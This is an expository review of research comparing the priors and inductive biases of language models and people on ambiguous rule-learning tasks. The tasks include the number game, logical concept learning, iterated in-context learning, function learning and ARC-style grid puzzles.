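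| Chosen feature | No help | Eight conflicting examples | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 8% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74% |
| Length | 1% | 24% | 72% | 19% | 57% |
| Words in capitals | 2% | 44% | 13% | 38% | 44% |
| Final punctuation | 1% | 2% | 3% | about 15% | 49% |

Every method worked for films and restaurants, but none made the model reliably follow punctuation. Even with explanations, the model scored only 49%, which is what a model that ignored both features would score. For davinci, explanations and conflicting examples helped, but instructions did not help on average.

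A strong prior alone doesn't easily explain why the eight conflicting examples failed. For a Bayesian learner that expects one label in ten to be wrong, the eight together would favour punctuation by about 43 million to 1. It seems more likely that the model never considered punctuation as a rule, or didn't reliably notice it. Si and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble recognising some features, such as shared words. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of ability as well as a preference. One could test the model's ability by using only positive reviews and letting the labels depend on punctuation alone.

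Si and colleagues also found that a hint in the prompt sometimes worked better than examples that removed the ambiguity. This fits the idea that in-context learning is partly recognising a task the model already knows.

### Ambiguous examples for newer models

In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) used the same design with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. In one task, a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and the model has to name a yellow cube. People, including very young children, generally go by shape.

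The models also preferred shape on average, usually more strongly with photographs than with text. In text, mentioning colour before shape made them more likely to choose by colour. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the order as a sign of importance, because people tend to mention what matters first. In one of the text tasks, Claude and GPT-4o mini didn't extend the new word to any object that matched on only one feature, so there was no preference to measure. Such a test therefore measures a model's preference under a particular kind of prompt, and a different wording might give a different result.

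*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) instead keeps the prompt's wording fixed and varies how ambiguous the examples are. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters were more accurate when the examples fit only one rule than when they fit several. The gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight, as expected from Bayes' rule.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reliably show whether a task is ambiguous. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote programs from underspecified descriptions, making ten attempts at each task. On 50% to 73% of the tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model, all ten programs behaved indistinguishably. The models found the intended reading more often with 25 attempts than with one, but on many tasks they kept choosing the same reading, much as all five definers in the first ARC pipeline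 wrote the arithmetic rule.

Examples can also leave it unclear how general a rule should be. If several tigers are striped, the rule might be about tigers, felines or mammals. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tests such choices with made-up categories arranged in a tree. Eight worked examples helped models on the deeper trees when the examples used trees of the same depth, but examples from the simplest trees did not significantly improve results.

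In a small informal experiment with puzzles adapted from that dataset, most models seemed to generalise to a fixed level, whatever the puzzle's logic required. Some puzzles called for a narrow category and others for the broader one above it, and a model's accuracies on the two kinds added up to roughly 100%. This would happen if a model chose the broad category on a fixed share $q$ of all puzzles, since it would be right on a share $q$ of the broad puzzles and $1-q$ of the narrow ones. Random guessing would also give a total of 100%, so the total alone doesn't show that a model has a preference. DeepSeek V3 did seem to prefer the broad category, because it often gave that answer on both kinds of puzzle.

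### A chain of questions that settles on the prior

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a method that psychologists use on people. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they told it a man's age and asked what age he would reach. If GPT-4 answered 80, they drew a random age between 1 and 80 and asked about a man of that age. They repeated this step with each new answer.

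If the model draws each answer from its posterior, the answers eventually follow its prior. Suppose a model has a prior of 0.8 on rule A and 0.2 on rule B. Each question contains a datum, either $x$ or something else, and $x$ has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.4 under B. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = 0.9, \qquad P(A \mid \text{not } x) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.4.$$

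If the model's last answer was A, the researcher generates the next datum from A, so it is $x$ with probability 0.9. The chance that the next answer is also A is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. If the last answer was B, the chance of moving to A is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. With many chains running at once, the share $s$ at A stops changing when

$$s = 0.85\,s + 0.60\,(1 - s),$$

which gives $s = 0.8$, the prior. The starting point soon stops mattering: a chain that begins at B has a 60% chance of being at A after one step, 75% after two and about 79% after three.

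The same argument works for any number of rules. If the current answers $h$ follow the prior, the next answers $h'$ do too, because

$$\sum_h P(h) \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h' \mid d) = \sum_d P(d)\,P(h' \mid d) = P(h').$$

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed this process in 2007 as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the idea to language models that train repeatedly on their own output, where the model's inductive biases serve as the prior. Zhu and Griffiths didn't train GPT-4 further, so its prior did not change.

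### GPT-4's priors and people's

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity. They set the temperature to 1, so the model sampled its answers in proportion to their probabilities. Besides lifespans, they asked about film takings and running times, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. They estimated that the chains for lifespans settled after two steps and those for film takings after 11.

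For all six quantities, GPT-4's most common answers were about the same as people's. The distributions sometimes differed in shape, especially for pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, probably because they think of modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more accurate. Zhu and Griffiths had the human results only as published graphs, so they compared the distributions by eye and did not measure how closely they matched.

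They also asked GPT-4 how strongly a protein affects a gene, given how often the gene was active in 16 DNA fragments exposed to the protein and 16 that were not. The prior they recovered looked much like people's, and they used it to predict new judgements by GPT-4. For proteins that activate the gene, the typical error was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that suppress the gene, the recovered prior had a slightly larger error (0.27 compared with 0.26), though its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgements. These results are therefore only weak evidence that the method found GPT-4's prior.

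The method also requires the researcher to generate data with the same probabilities the model assigns. In the two-rule example, suppose the model assigns $x$ a probability of 0.1 under B, while the researcher still uses 0.4. The chain then settles on 86% for A, although the prior is 80%. A uniform distribution is reasonable for the age of a man met at a random point in his life. In another test, Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 a date for human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would arrive. They drew each new date uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer, which is harder to justify. The median answer, 2042, may partly reflect that choice.

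*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) applies the same method to a game in which one player decides how much to trust another, and reports that GPT-4.1's prior was close to people's.

### Models that always give the same answer

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, object that a model may not be sampling from a posterior. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, it will give that answer almost every time, even at a temperature of 1. The chain may then settle on what they call a "false prior".

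Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips came up heads and had it predict the number of heads in another 100. They used the prediction to generate ten new flips for the next round. Over many rounds, most of these chains moved close to 0% or 100% heads. If this reflects GPT-4's prior, that prior would favor coins that land the same way almost every time, though chains with human participants show a similar pattern.

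Cui and Yu point out that a model could produce this result just by copying the proportion it is given. Given three heads in ten flips, it predicts 30 in 100, and the next ten flips contain three heads on average but sometimes more or fewer. Eventually, all ten flips land the same way, so the model predicts 0 or 100 heads and every later set of flips is the same. The expected proportion of heads never changes, so a chain that starts with $k$ heads out of ten ends at all heads with probability $k/10$. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, so copying would also have produced a roughly symmetrical split between the two extremes.

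The proposed remedy is to start chains from different values. A model that samples from its posterior should reach the same distribution from any reasonable start, but a model that copies will give results that depend on the starting value.

| Model | Where the coin chains settled | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes, as copying predicts |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around 50% heads | No |
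| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low proportions of heads | No |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | All tails | No |

For lifespans, every model reached similar distributions from different starting points. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so copying is a possible but unproven explanation of its coin results.

The test can show that a model isn't sampling from its posterior, but a model could pass without sampling from it. GPT-4o reached all heads from every starting point because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only outcome where a chain could get stuck. Cui and Yu don't think this result reflects a belief about coins.

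The two-rule example has the same problem. If the model always gives its more probable rule, then for any prior on A between 31% and 86%, it answers A after $x$ and B otherwise. Its chains therefore settle on 80% for A, whatever the prior is within that range and wherever they start. Asking one question many times would be a more direct check. After a datum other than $x$, a model with a prior of 80% on A should answer A 40% of the time if it samples from its posterior, and never if it always gives the more probable rule.

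Changing the temperature can also change the apparent prior. If each answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the answers' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. With two possible answers, a model with a prior of 80% on A would then choose A about 94% of the time. Its weights would be the same, but a researcher who took the result at face value would report a different prior.

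The method works only if language models follow Bayes' rule closely enough, which seems to depend on the task. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models often started with biased priors about coins but updated broadly in line with Bayes' rule after enough flips. However, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models fell far short of Bayesian updating.

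### Rough and smooth functions

For rules that turn one number into another, researchers can compare a model's predictions with those of Bayesian learners whose priors they know. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses *Gaussian processes*, which are priors over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. For inputs a distance $\delta$ apart, the correlation might be $e^{-\delta}$, which gives jagged curves, or $e^{-\delta^2/2}$, which gives smooth ones. At a distance of 0.1, these correlations are about 0.90 and 0.995.

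The researchers gave Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy points from a random function and asked them to predict its value at a new input. With enough points, the models' errors generally came close to those of a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. The researchers then calculated how probable each prediction was under several kernels. For functions of one input, the predictions were most probable under the roughest kernel and least probable under the smoothest, whichever kind of function had generated the points. People, by contrast, tend to expect smooth functions.

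But this measure favours rough kernels, because they usually spread their predictions more widely. A prediction 3 units from the centre of a normal distribution is 18 times as probable when the standard deviation is 3 as when it is 1. Akata and colleagues checked this by scoring predictions from a Gaussian process with the smooth kernel, and found that these were also more probable under the rough kernel.

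Correcting for this effect removed the preference for rough kernels in some cases. Functions that change over short distances still fit the models' predictions better than functions that change slowly, so some difference from people may be real. For functions of three or four inputs, the smoothest kernel fit best even without the correction.

Akata and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on smooth functions, using either correct answers or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for keeping its errors small. Both methods made the predictions more probable under smooth kernels and reduced the errors on new smooth functions. But when the points came from rough functions, fine-tuning on correct answers tended to make the predictions less probable, while reinforcement learning didn't. So fine-tuning on one set of functions changed the prior that the models brought to later prompts.

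### In-context learning and fine-tuning

The same examples can lead a model to different rules depending on whether they appear in the prompt or in fine-tuning data. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues tested this, mainly with Llama 3 8B, in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026). Each example was a pair of whole numbers below 100 with one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted as points, a straight line separates the two labels, and the researchers varied the angle of that line.

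The model reached similar accuracy whether it learned from examples in the prompt or from fine-tuning, but it made different mistakes. With a few examples in the prompt, it tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number. It was also biased towards the diagonal, as if the label depended on which number was larger. Its answers implied a line that was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. The fine-tuned model had a weaker bias towards the diagonal. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models showed similar patterns, especially with few examples.

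The order of the examples created another ambiguity. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, they fit both a rule about the numbers and a rule about position in the list. The model followed the position rule and gave each pair it was asked to label the next label in the alternation, even when the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. A researcher who alternated the labels for neatness might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the rule about the numbers.

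Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning in 18 open models on artificial languages. They measured similarity by correlating the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the prompted one gave to the same strings. The two were similar when both had only partly learned the language, and diverged as they learned it better. The early similarity may simply come from their shared pretrained model. In-context learning also depended much more than fine-tuning on which symbols the language used, even when the grammar was the same.

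Neither fine-tuning nor in-context learning is always better. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language and that the two did equally well on other languages. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that in-context learning generalises better in some cases, and that adding the model's in-context inferences to the fine-tuning data improves fine-tuning.

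The largest set of ambiguous tests used fine-tuning. In the 2026 project *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, each contest set two of 37 features against each other. For example, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on English code and Spanish prose. It went by language. Over 1,326 such contests, they found that they could give each feature $i$ a strength $s_i$ so that

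$$\Delta_{ij} \approx s_i - s_j,$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the average log-odds with which the model follows feature $i$ over feature $j$ when they conflict. Strengths fitted without a given pair predicted its winner 92% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. Naming the intended feature in the training prompt usually made the model more likely to learn it.

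AI agents did much of the coding. The project's human author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The single scale also had exceptions. When the model learned to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones, it relied on mood, but it relied on confidence when the training data paired confidence with sadness and hesitation with happiness. No fixed ranking of the two features can explain both results.

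## People and models compared on number and logic rules

Most of the tests so far involved only language models. To see how a model's preferences differ from people's, researchers have to give both the same ambiguous examples. Number puzzles are convenient for this comparison because a handful of numbers always fits many rules, and psychologists have been collecting people's answers since the 1990s.

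### The number game

In the number game, the hidden concept is a computer program that accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few of these numbers as examples and judges which others the program accepts. In Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), eight people played the game, rating 30 test numbers for each set of examples.

After a single example, such as 16, people rated most numbers about equally, with slightly higher ratings for numbers like 8 and 17. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they accepted numbers close to the examples, and their ratings dropped below 50% two or three steps outside the range.

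Tenenbaum explained all of this with one Bayesian model, which has 5,083 concepts. Of these, 5,050 are the possible intervals, such as "from 16 to 23". The other 33 are arithmetic rules: odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers ending in a given digit. A parameter, $\lambda$, is the share of prior probability divided equally among the arithmetic rules. The intervals get the remaining $1-\lambda$, with more of it on those of medium length. At $\lambda = 1/2$, each arithmetic rule has a prior of about 1.5% and the average interval about 0.01%.

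The likelihood follows the size principle. To judge a new number $y$ after seeing the examples $X$, the model adds up the posteriors of all the concepts that contain it:

$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h \,:\, y \in h} P(h \mid X).$$

This sum explains why people hedge after one example and become decisive after four. Suppose there are only three concepts, with equal priors: the powers of two (6 members), the squares (10) and the even numbers (50). After the example 16, their posteriors are 58%, 35% and 7%. The model gives 64 a probability of 100%, because it belongs to all three concepts, and gives 8 a probability of 65%, 9 a probability of 35% and 10 a probability of 7%. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the squares are ruled out and the even numbers have almost no weight left, so every probability is close to 0% or 100%. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, no concept dominates in this way. The interval from 16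 to 23 is favored over the one from 15 to 24 by only $(10/8)^4$, or 2.4 to 1, and the posterior is spread over many similar intervals.

The model's predictions explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings ($R^2 = 0.91$). A version that ignored the size of concepts explained 74%, and a version that always chose the smallest concept containing the examples explained 47%.

### People and o1-mini

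Bazigaran and Sohn used the game to compare people with o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The human answers came from Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi's dataset of 255 example sets, each with one to four numbers. At least nine people answered yes or no for each target number. Bazigaran and Sohn asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 for each of the 255 sets and averaged its answers over ten trials.

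They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare both sets of answers with several versions of the Bayesian model. The divergence is 0 when two patterns of answers are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| $\lambda$ and noise level fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
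| Uses only the concept with the highest posterior | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the size of concepts | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the concept with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The baseline Bayesian model describes people much better than it describes o1-mini, mostly because it fits o1-mini poorly when there is only one example. Given just 43, o1-mini accepted only that number, while people also accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared an arithmetic property with it. With four examples, the model fit o1-mini about as well as it fit people.

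The fitted value of $\lambda$ was 0.9 for people and 1.0 for o1-mini, and a value of 1.0 puts no weight on intervals. This is consistent with the responses to the examples 10 and 3, where people's acceptance of other numbers fell gradually with distance from the examples and o1-mini's did not. However, the two values are close, and the model fits o1-mini too poorly (0.49) to support firm conclusions about the fitted parameters.

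### A learner without a prior

The version that best matched o1-mini has no prior weights and picks the concept with the highest likelihood. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini depends more on likelihood than on a prior. This seems to count against the claim that a learner can't choose a rule by fit alone.

But this learner does have a prior, because someone gave it a list of concepts. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, sets of numbers from 1 to 100, and the list contains only a few thousand of them. Picking the listed concept with the highest likelihood is mathematically the same as picking the one with the highest posterior when all listed concepts have equal prior weight and all other sets have none. Without the list, a learner that goes by likelihood alone would never accept a number it hadn't seen. Tenenbaum deliberately restricted the list to concepts that people would find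 plausible, which is why it includes "powers of two" but not "powers of two except 32".

This version also does well on single examples because the list includes intervals of one number. After 43, the concept with the highest likelihood is "43 and nothing else". In the baseline model, the prior stops that concept from winning. "Numbers ending in 3" has a tenth of the likelihood, but on Tenenbaum's list, with equal weights within each family, it has about 150 times the prior, so it wins by 15 to 1. Without the prior weights, the learner repeats a single example, as o1-mini tended to do, instead of generalising from it.

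So the finding doesn't count against the argument. It may still be informative about o1-mini, which behaved after one example as if the narrowest concept on the list were always right. The answers fit equally well with a strong prior for narrow concepts. This behavior is also hard to reconcile with the fitted $\lambda$ of 1.0, which rules out every interval, including those containing only one number.

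Evidence from people also suggests that the choice of the list of concepts matters a lot. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) used the same human dataset and a list of 5,084 concepts. On held-out sets of examples, the standard model's predictions correlated at 0.66 with people's answers. Giving each concept its own prior weight, fitted to other human answers, raised this only to 0.67. Also fitting how strongly each concept predicts each number, which in effect rewrites the concepts, raised it to 0.78. A neural network that first learned to imitate the Bayesian model and then trained on human answers reached 0.81.

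For the pair 66 and 78, for example, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 53%, but people mostly miss that rule or don't find it convincing. Some of the improvement from 0.67 to 0.78 could also come from answering habits that have little to do with concepts, so it doesn't measure only what the list leaves out.

People may also rely less on the size of concepts than Tenenbaum's small study suggested. Bazigaran and Sohn's model version without concept size fit people's responses slightly better than the baseline. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes AI agents that searched for better models of the same 272,700 human responses. The best model they found treats each example as weaker evidence than an ideal Bayesian would and gives extra prior weight to some concepts, such as "numbers above 50".

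### Newer models

o1-mini is now an old model, and the other models that Bazigaran and Sohn tried were less systematic than it was. DeepSeek-V3 largely failed to go beyond the examples, and Llama 3 8B sometimes accepted nearly every number or none.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader comparison of people and models. It covers 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 and 258 psychology experiments on commonsense reasoning, on topics from moral judgement to concept learning. Each model answered each question ten times, and the researchers compared its average answers with people's.

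Across all the text experiments, the $R^2$ between the best model's average answers and people's was 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Larger models did better. Most of the experiments don't involve rule learning, so these figures are weak evidence about number rules in particular.

When Wu and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers barely varied, so they asked it to state how people's answers would be distributed. Bazigaran and Sohn instead asked o1-mini for a plain yes or no. Suppose a learner that has seen 43 thinks there is a 30% chance that the program accepts 53. It may well give the sensible answer, no, all ten times. Among nine people with the same belief, a few might guess yes, and the average would look like graded generalisation. Some of o1-mini's failure to generalise from one example could therefore come from the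 way it turns probabilities into answers.

### Logical rules

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, found a much closer match between people and a language model. Their task comes from a 2016 experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, in which people had to work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". In each round, the learner sees one to five objects that differ in size, colour and shape, decides which are wudsy, and then gets the correct labels. The task has 25 rounds and about 75 objects in all.

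The experiment used 112 rules. Of these, 34 combine features with words like "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 depend on the other objects in the group, as in "the only medium-sized object".

The best earlier account of people's answers was a Bayesian model with a "language of thought". It builds rules from logical parts such as "and", "not" and "for all", and gives each rule a prior that depends on its parts. Researchers pick the parts by hand and fit the parts' weights to human answers.

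The language models received the objects as text, such as "medium blue rectangle". Without any extra training, Gemma 7B, a small open model, labelled 79.5% of the objects correctly, compared with 77.4% for people. Loo and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the share of people who called each object wudsy. On new lists of objects, its predictions explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers and did better than the Bayesian model. When they fine-tuned it on the correct labels instead, it learned the rules more accurately, but its predictions explained only 57.6% of the variation.

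The two versions of Gemma started from the same weights and trained on the same objects, so the difference between 84.8% and 57.6% came from the labels. A model can therefore become very good at finding the rules without learning them the way people do. The difference also makes the contrast with o1-mini less striking, because o1-mini was not trained on human answers to the game.

Loo and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly changed the weights of concepts Gemma already had, which would make its prior more like people's. Their best evidence is a test on 20 rules they left out of training. The model fit people's answers to these about as well as a model trained on all 112 rules, presumably because the missing rules shared logical parts with the others. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on two rules about the most and least common colour in a group, which need a different kind of concept.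 However, people forget earlier rounds and make careless mistakes, and a model that learns to predict these errors will also fit their answers better, so the improvement can't all be counted as a change in the prior.

In another experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule as well as label the objects. For the simpler rules, the stated rule matched its own labels 96% of the time. For rules that depend on the rest of the group, it never ended with the correct rule and instead combined features of earlier examples. For instance, when the rule was "the only blue circle", it ended with "small blue circle", which gets 98% of the labels right. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar, because they don't expect one object's label to depend on the others. This expectation would be a prior about what sort of rule an experimenter is likely to choose.

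They conclude that language models may offer a new theory of human logical concepts, rather than just another way to implement the Bayesian one. They add that their results don't show whether the advantage comes from more humanlike concepts or from a more humanlike way of updating on evidence.

### Rules proposed in words

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, generated candidate rules and weighted them in separate steps. A language model reads the examples and proposes up to 100 rules in plain English. Another step translates each rule into a short program that determines which numbers or objects the rule covers. A Bayesian formula then weights the rules by likelihood and prior.

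Ellis tried two priors. The first used the probability that a small pretrained language model assigned to the sentence stating each rule, so more probable wording made a rule more plausible. The second converted each sentence into 384 numerical features and fitted their weights to human answers.

In the number game, the model matched people's ratings fairly well with the pretrained prior and very closely with the fitted prior. GPT-4's direct answers were quite unlike people's. On the logical rules, the model with the fitted prior explained 81% of the variation in people's answers, and fitting the prior was critical to this result.

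The need for fitting shows that a language model can be good at proposing rules and still give them the wrong weights. Part of the problem is that Ellis found the pretrained prior to be highly sensitive to phrasing. "Not a circle" and "a triangle or a rectangle" pick out the same objects in this task, but a prior over sentences can give them very different probabilities. The result is therefore weaker evidence about which rules a language model treats as likely, especially since the prior came from a model with only 350 million parameters. A larger model, or a better way of measuring the probability it gives each rule, might have reduced the need for correction.

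The proposals also act as a prior, because a rule that the language model never generates can't be chosen, however well it fits. The Bayesian model with hand-picked logical parts is limited in the same way, but more strictly. Ellis invented the rules about the most and least common colour to test this limitation, and found that the Bayesian model couldn't express either. Sixteen new participants learned both quickly. The system that generates rules in English predicted this, using a prior fitted to people's answers on the original rules.

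Fitting the system to people also made it more accurate, as one would expect if people's priors suit rules that people invent. When Ellis fitted it for accuracy alone, it slightly outperformed people but predicted their answers less well, much like the version of Gemma trained on correct labels.

### Learning a ranking

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (Han and McClelland, 2025) bears on how strongly a model keeps a prior that differs from people's. Han and McClelland gave 72 people and three fine-tuned language models the same eight statements to learn. Each statement compared two neighbours in a ranking of five famous Americans by invented chess ability. Some versions ranked Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and others ranked him below.

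After training, the learners judged every pair in both orders. Among the 54 people who had learned the statements well enough, average accuracy was 90% when Einstein ranked higher and 86% when Presley did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models scored 79% and 73%, a statistically significant difference. Han and McClelland conclude that prior expectations influenced the models more than they influenced people.

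The results don't support this very well, since the drop was 4.6 percentage points for people and 5.8 for the models. There were far more model runs than people, and the runs varied less, so a drop of similar size was easier to detect in the models. Han and McClelland acknowledge that people may also have been somewhat sensitive and that they would need a larger sample to tell.

More convincing evidence from the same experiment is that the fine-tuned models got every training statement right but did no better than chance when the test reversed the order of the two names. A learner can fit all eight training statements by working out the ranking or by memorising eight separate answers, but the memorised answers don't help with a reversed pair. Many people reported keeping the whole ranking in mind, and they were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who didn't. Llama 3.1 70B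 answered almost perfectly when its prompt included the ranking, so it could use a ranking but didn't form one from the statements. This difference in inductive bias between people and models is much larger than the effect of expectations about Einstein.

### Choosing the next example

In all these tests, someone else chose the examples. A learner that chooses its own can test which of two rules is right when both fit the examples so far, but only if it thinks of both rules. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, let them propose other triples, and said whether each one fit. The rule was "increasing numbers". Only about one person in five named it correctly on the first attempt.

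Many people assumed that the rule was "add two each time" and tested triples like 8, 10, 12. The actual rule also accepts every triple of this kind, so these tests can't distinguish the two rules, but testing 1, 2, 3 would. Testing triples that fit one's guess does work if the guess is too broad. For example, someone who suspects "even numbers" when the rule is "add two each time" might try 10, 4, 8 and learn from the rejection. A learner's prior therefore affects both which evidence it collects and how it interprets that evidence.

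In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 100 children tried to open five boxes with 13 keys. Each box opened with the key whose number matched the number of shapes on the box, but the researchers had told the children to match colours. Within five minutes, 66% opened all the boxes. Only 15% then used the true rule to choose keys for new boxes. The others could have opened the original boxes by trial and error, without learning why each key worked.

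Language models also proposed rules for the boxes, written as short programs. GPT-5.2 opened every box with only one working rule at a time, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 were given ten at a time. A separate algorithm picked the most informative key to try next, so this is a better test of whether models can think of rules than of whether they choose good experiments.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) tests the choice of experiments more directly, with a version of Wason's task in which language models propose the triples. The rules come in groups of four, and the starting triple satisfies all four, so it can't show which one is correct. The model has to think of the rules itself. If it were given the four, two well-chosen triples could be enough to identify the correct one, because each answer would ideally eliminate half of the remaining rules.

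A language model wrote most of the rules, but one in each group came from descriptions that people had given in number-game studies, such as "prime" or "ends with 6". The researchers left out descriptions that mentioned explicit ranges of numbers, so the human rules in the test are all arithmetic, and the test can't show whether models overlook the intervals that people readily consider.

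## People and models compared on grid puzzles

Coloured grids allow far more rules than short lists of numbers do, which leaves more room for people and models to prefer different ones. ARC is also useful for studying priors because Chollet wrote down the prior he expected solvers to have.

Chollet built the ARC puzzles from the concepts of core knowledge. These include objects, number, and simple geometry and spatial relations (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). He also assumed a simplicity principle, under which a simple combination of these concepts that fits the demonstrations is a better description than a complicated one. He wanted ARC's priors to be "as close as possible to innate human priors", so that the puzzles would allow a fair comparison between people and machines.

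The simplicity principle is of little use without the list of core concepts, because the length of a rule's description depends on the language, and the concepts supply one. In that language, "the side of the block" is short, but there is no term for a colour code. This is enough to reject the arithmetic rule for puzzle 3a301edc. However, a solver can't infer from the five training pairs that Chollet's list applies, so the solver must already have something like the list or learn it from other puzzles.

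### How designers handle ambiguity

Some designers say that their puzzles have more than one solution. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) created *ARCANA*, a set of 200 grid puzzles based on familiar things such as melting ice or rings threaded on a post. One of their four design principles is "human-aligned correctness". When several rules fit the examples, they choose the one "most natural to humans", which they describe as the one that is closest to everyday concepts and takes the least mental effort.

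Chen and colleagues compare ARC puzzles to an older kind of letter puzzle. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *xyz* change to? The rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" can't be applied to *xyz*, because nothing follows *z*. They prefer *wyz*, which they get by treating the end of the alphabet as a mirror image of the beginning and moving the first letter back by one. "Change the last letter to *d*" also fits the example and gives *xyd*, but most people would probably find that too literal.

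One of the *ARCANA* puzzles relies heavily on the designer's prior. It is based on Kepler's second law, which says that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Each input shows an orbit, two green lines that mark the start and end of a sweep, and the area between them in purple. The output shows the next sweep, so the solver has to draw a new end line that encloses the same area. Some of the green lines in the inputs are crooked, and if the new line could be crooked too, several different lines might enclose the right area. Chen and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming that solvers always prefer straight lines. They themselves call the puzzle a little far-fetched, and only one of six participants solved it, which suggests that a designer can be wrong about what people find natural.

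Testing puzzles on people is a more reliable check. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, ARC Prize required that at least two people solve each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in two attempts or fewer, and nine or ten people typically tried each one. This eliminates puzzles whose intended rule occurs only to the designer. It doesn't eliminate every ambiguous puzzle, since one that split ten people evenly between two rules would pass.

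### The rules behind correct answers

An answer grid alone rarely shows which rule a solver used, so Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models from 2025 for both the grid and the rule. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a collection of 480 that Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023. Each puzzle involves one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and the designers meant them to be easy for people. The human answers came from the 2023 study, whose participants drew the output grid and then described their rule.

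The researchers classified each rule by hand as matching the intended rule, fitting the demonstrations in an unintended way, or failing to fit them. Four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

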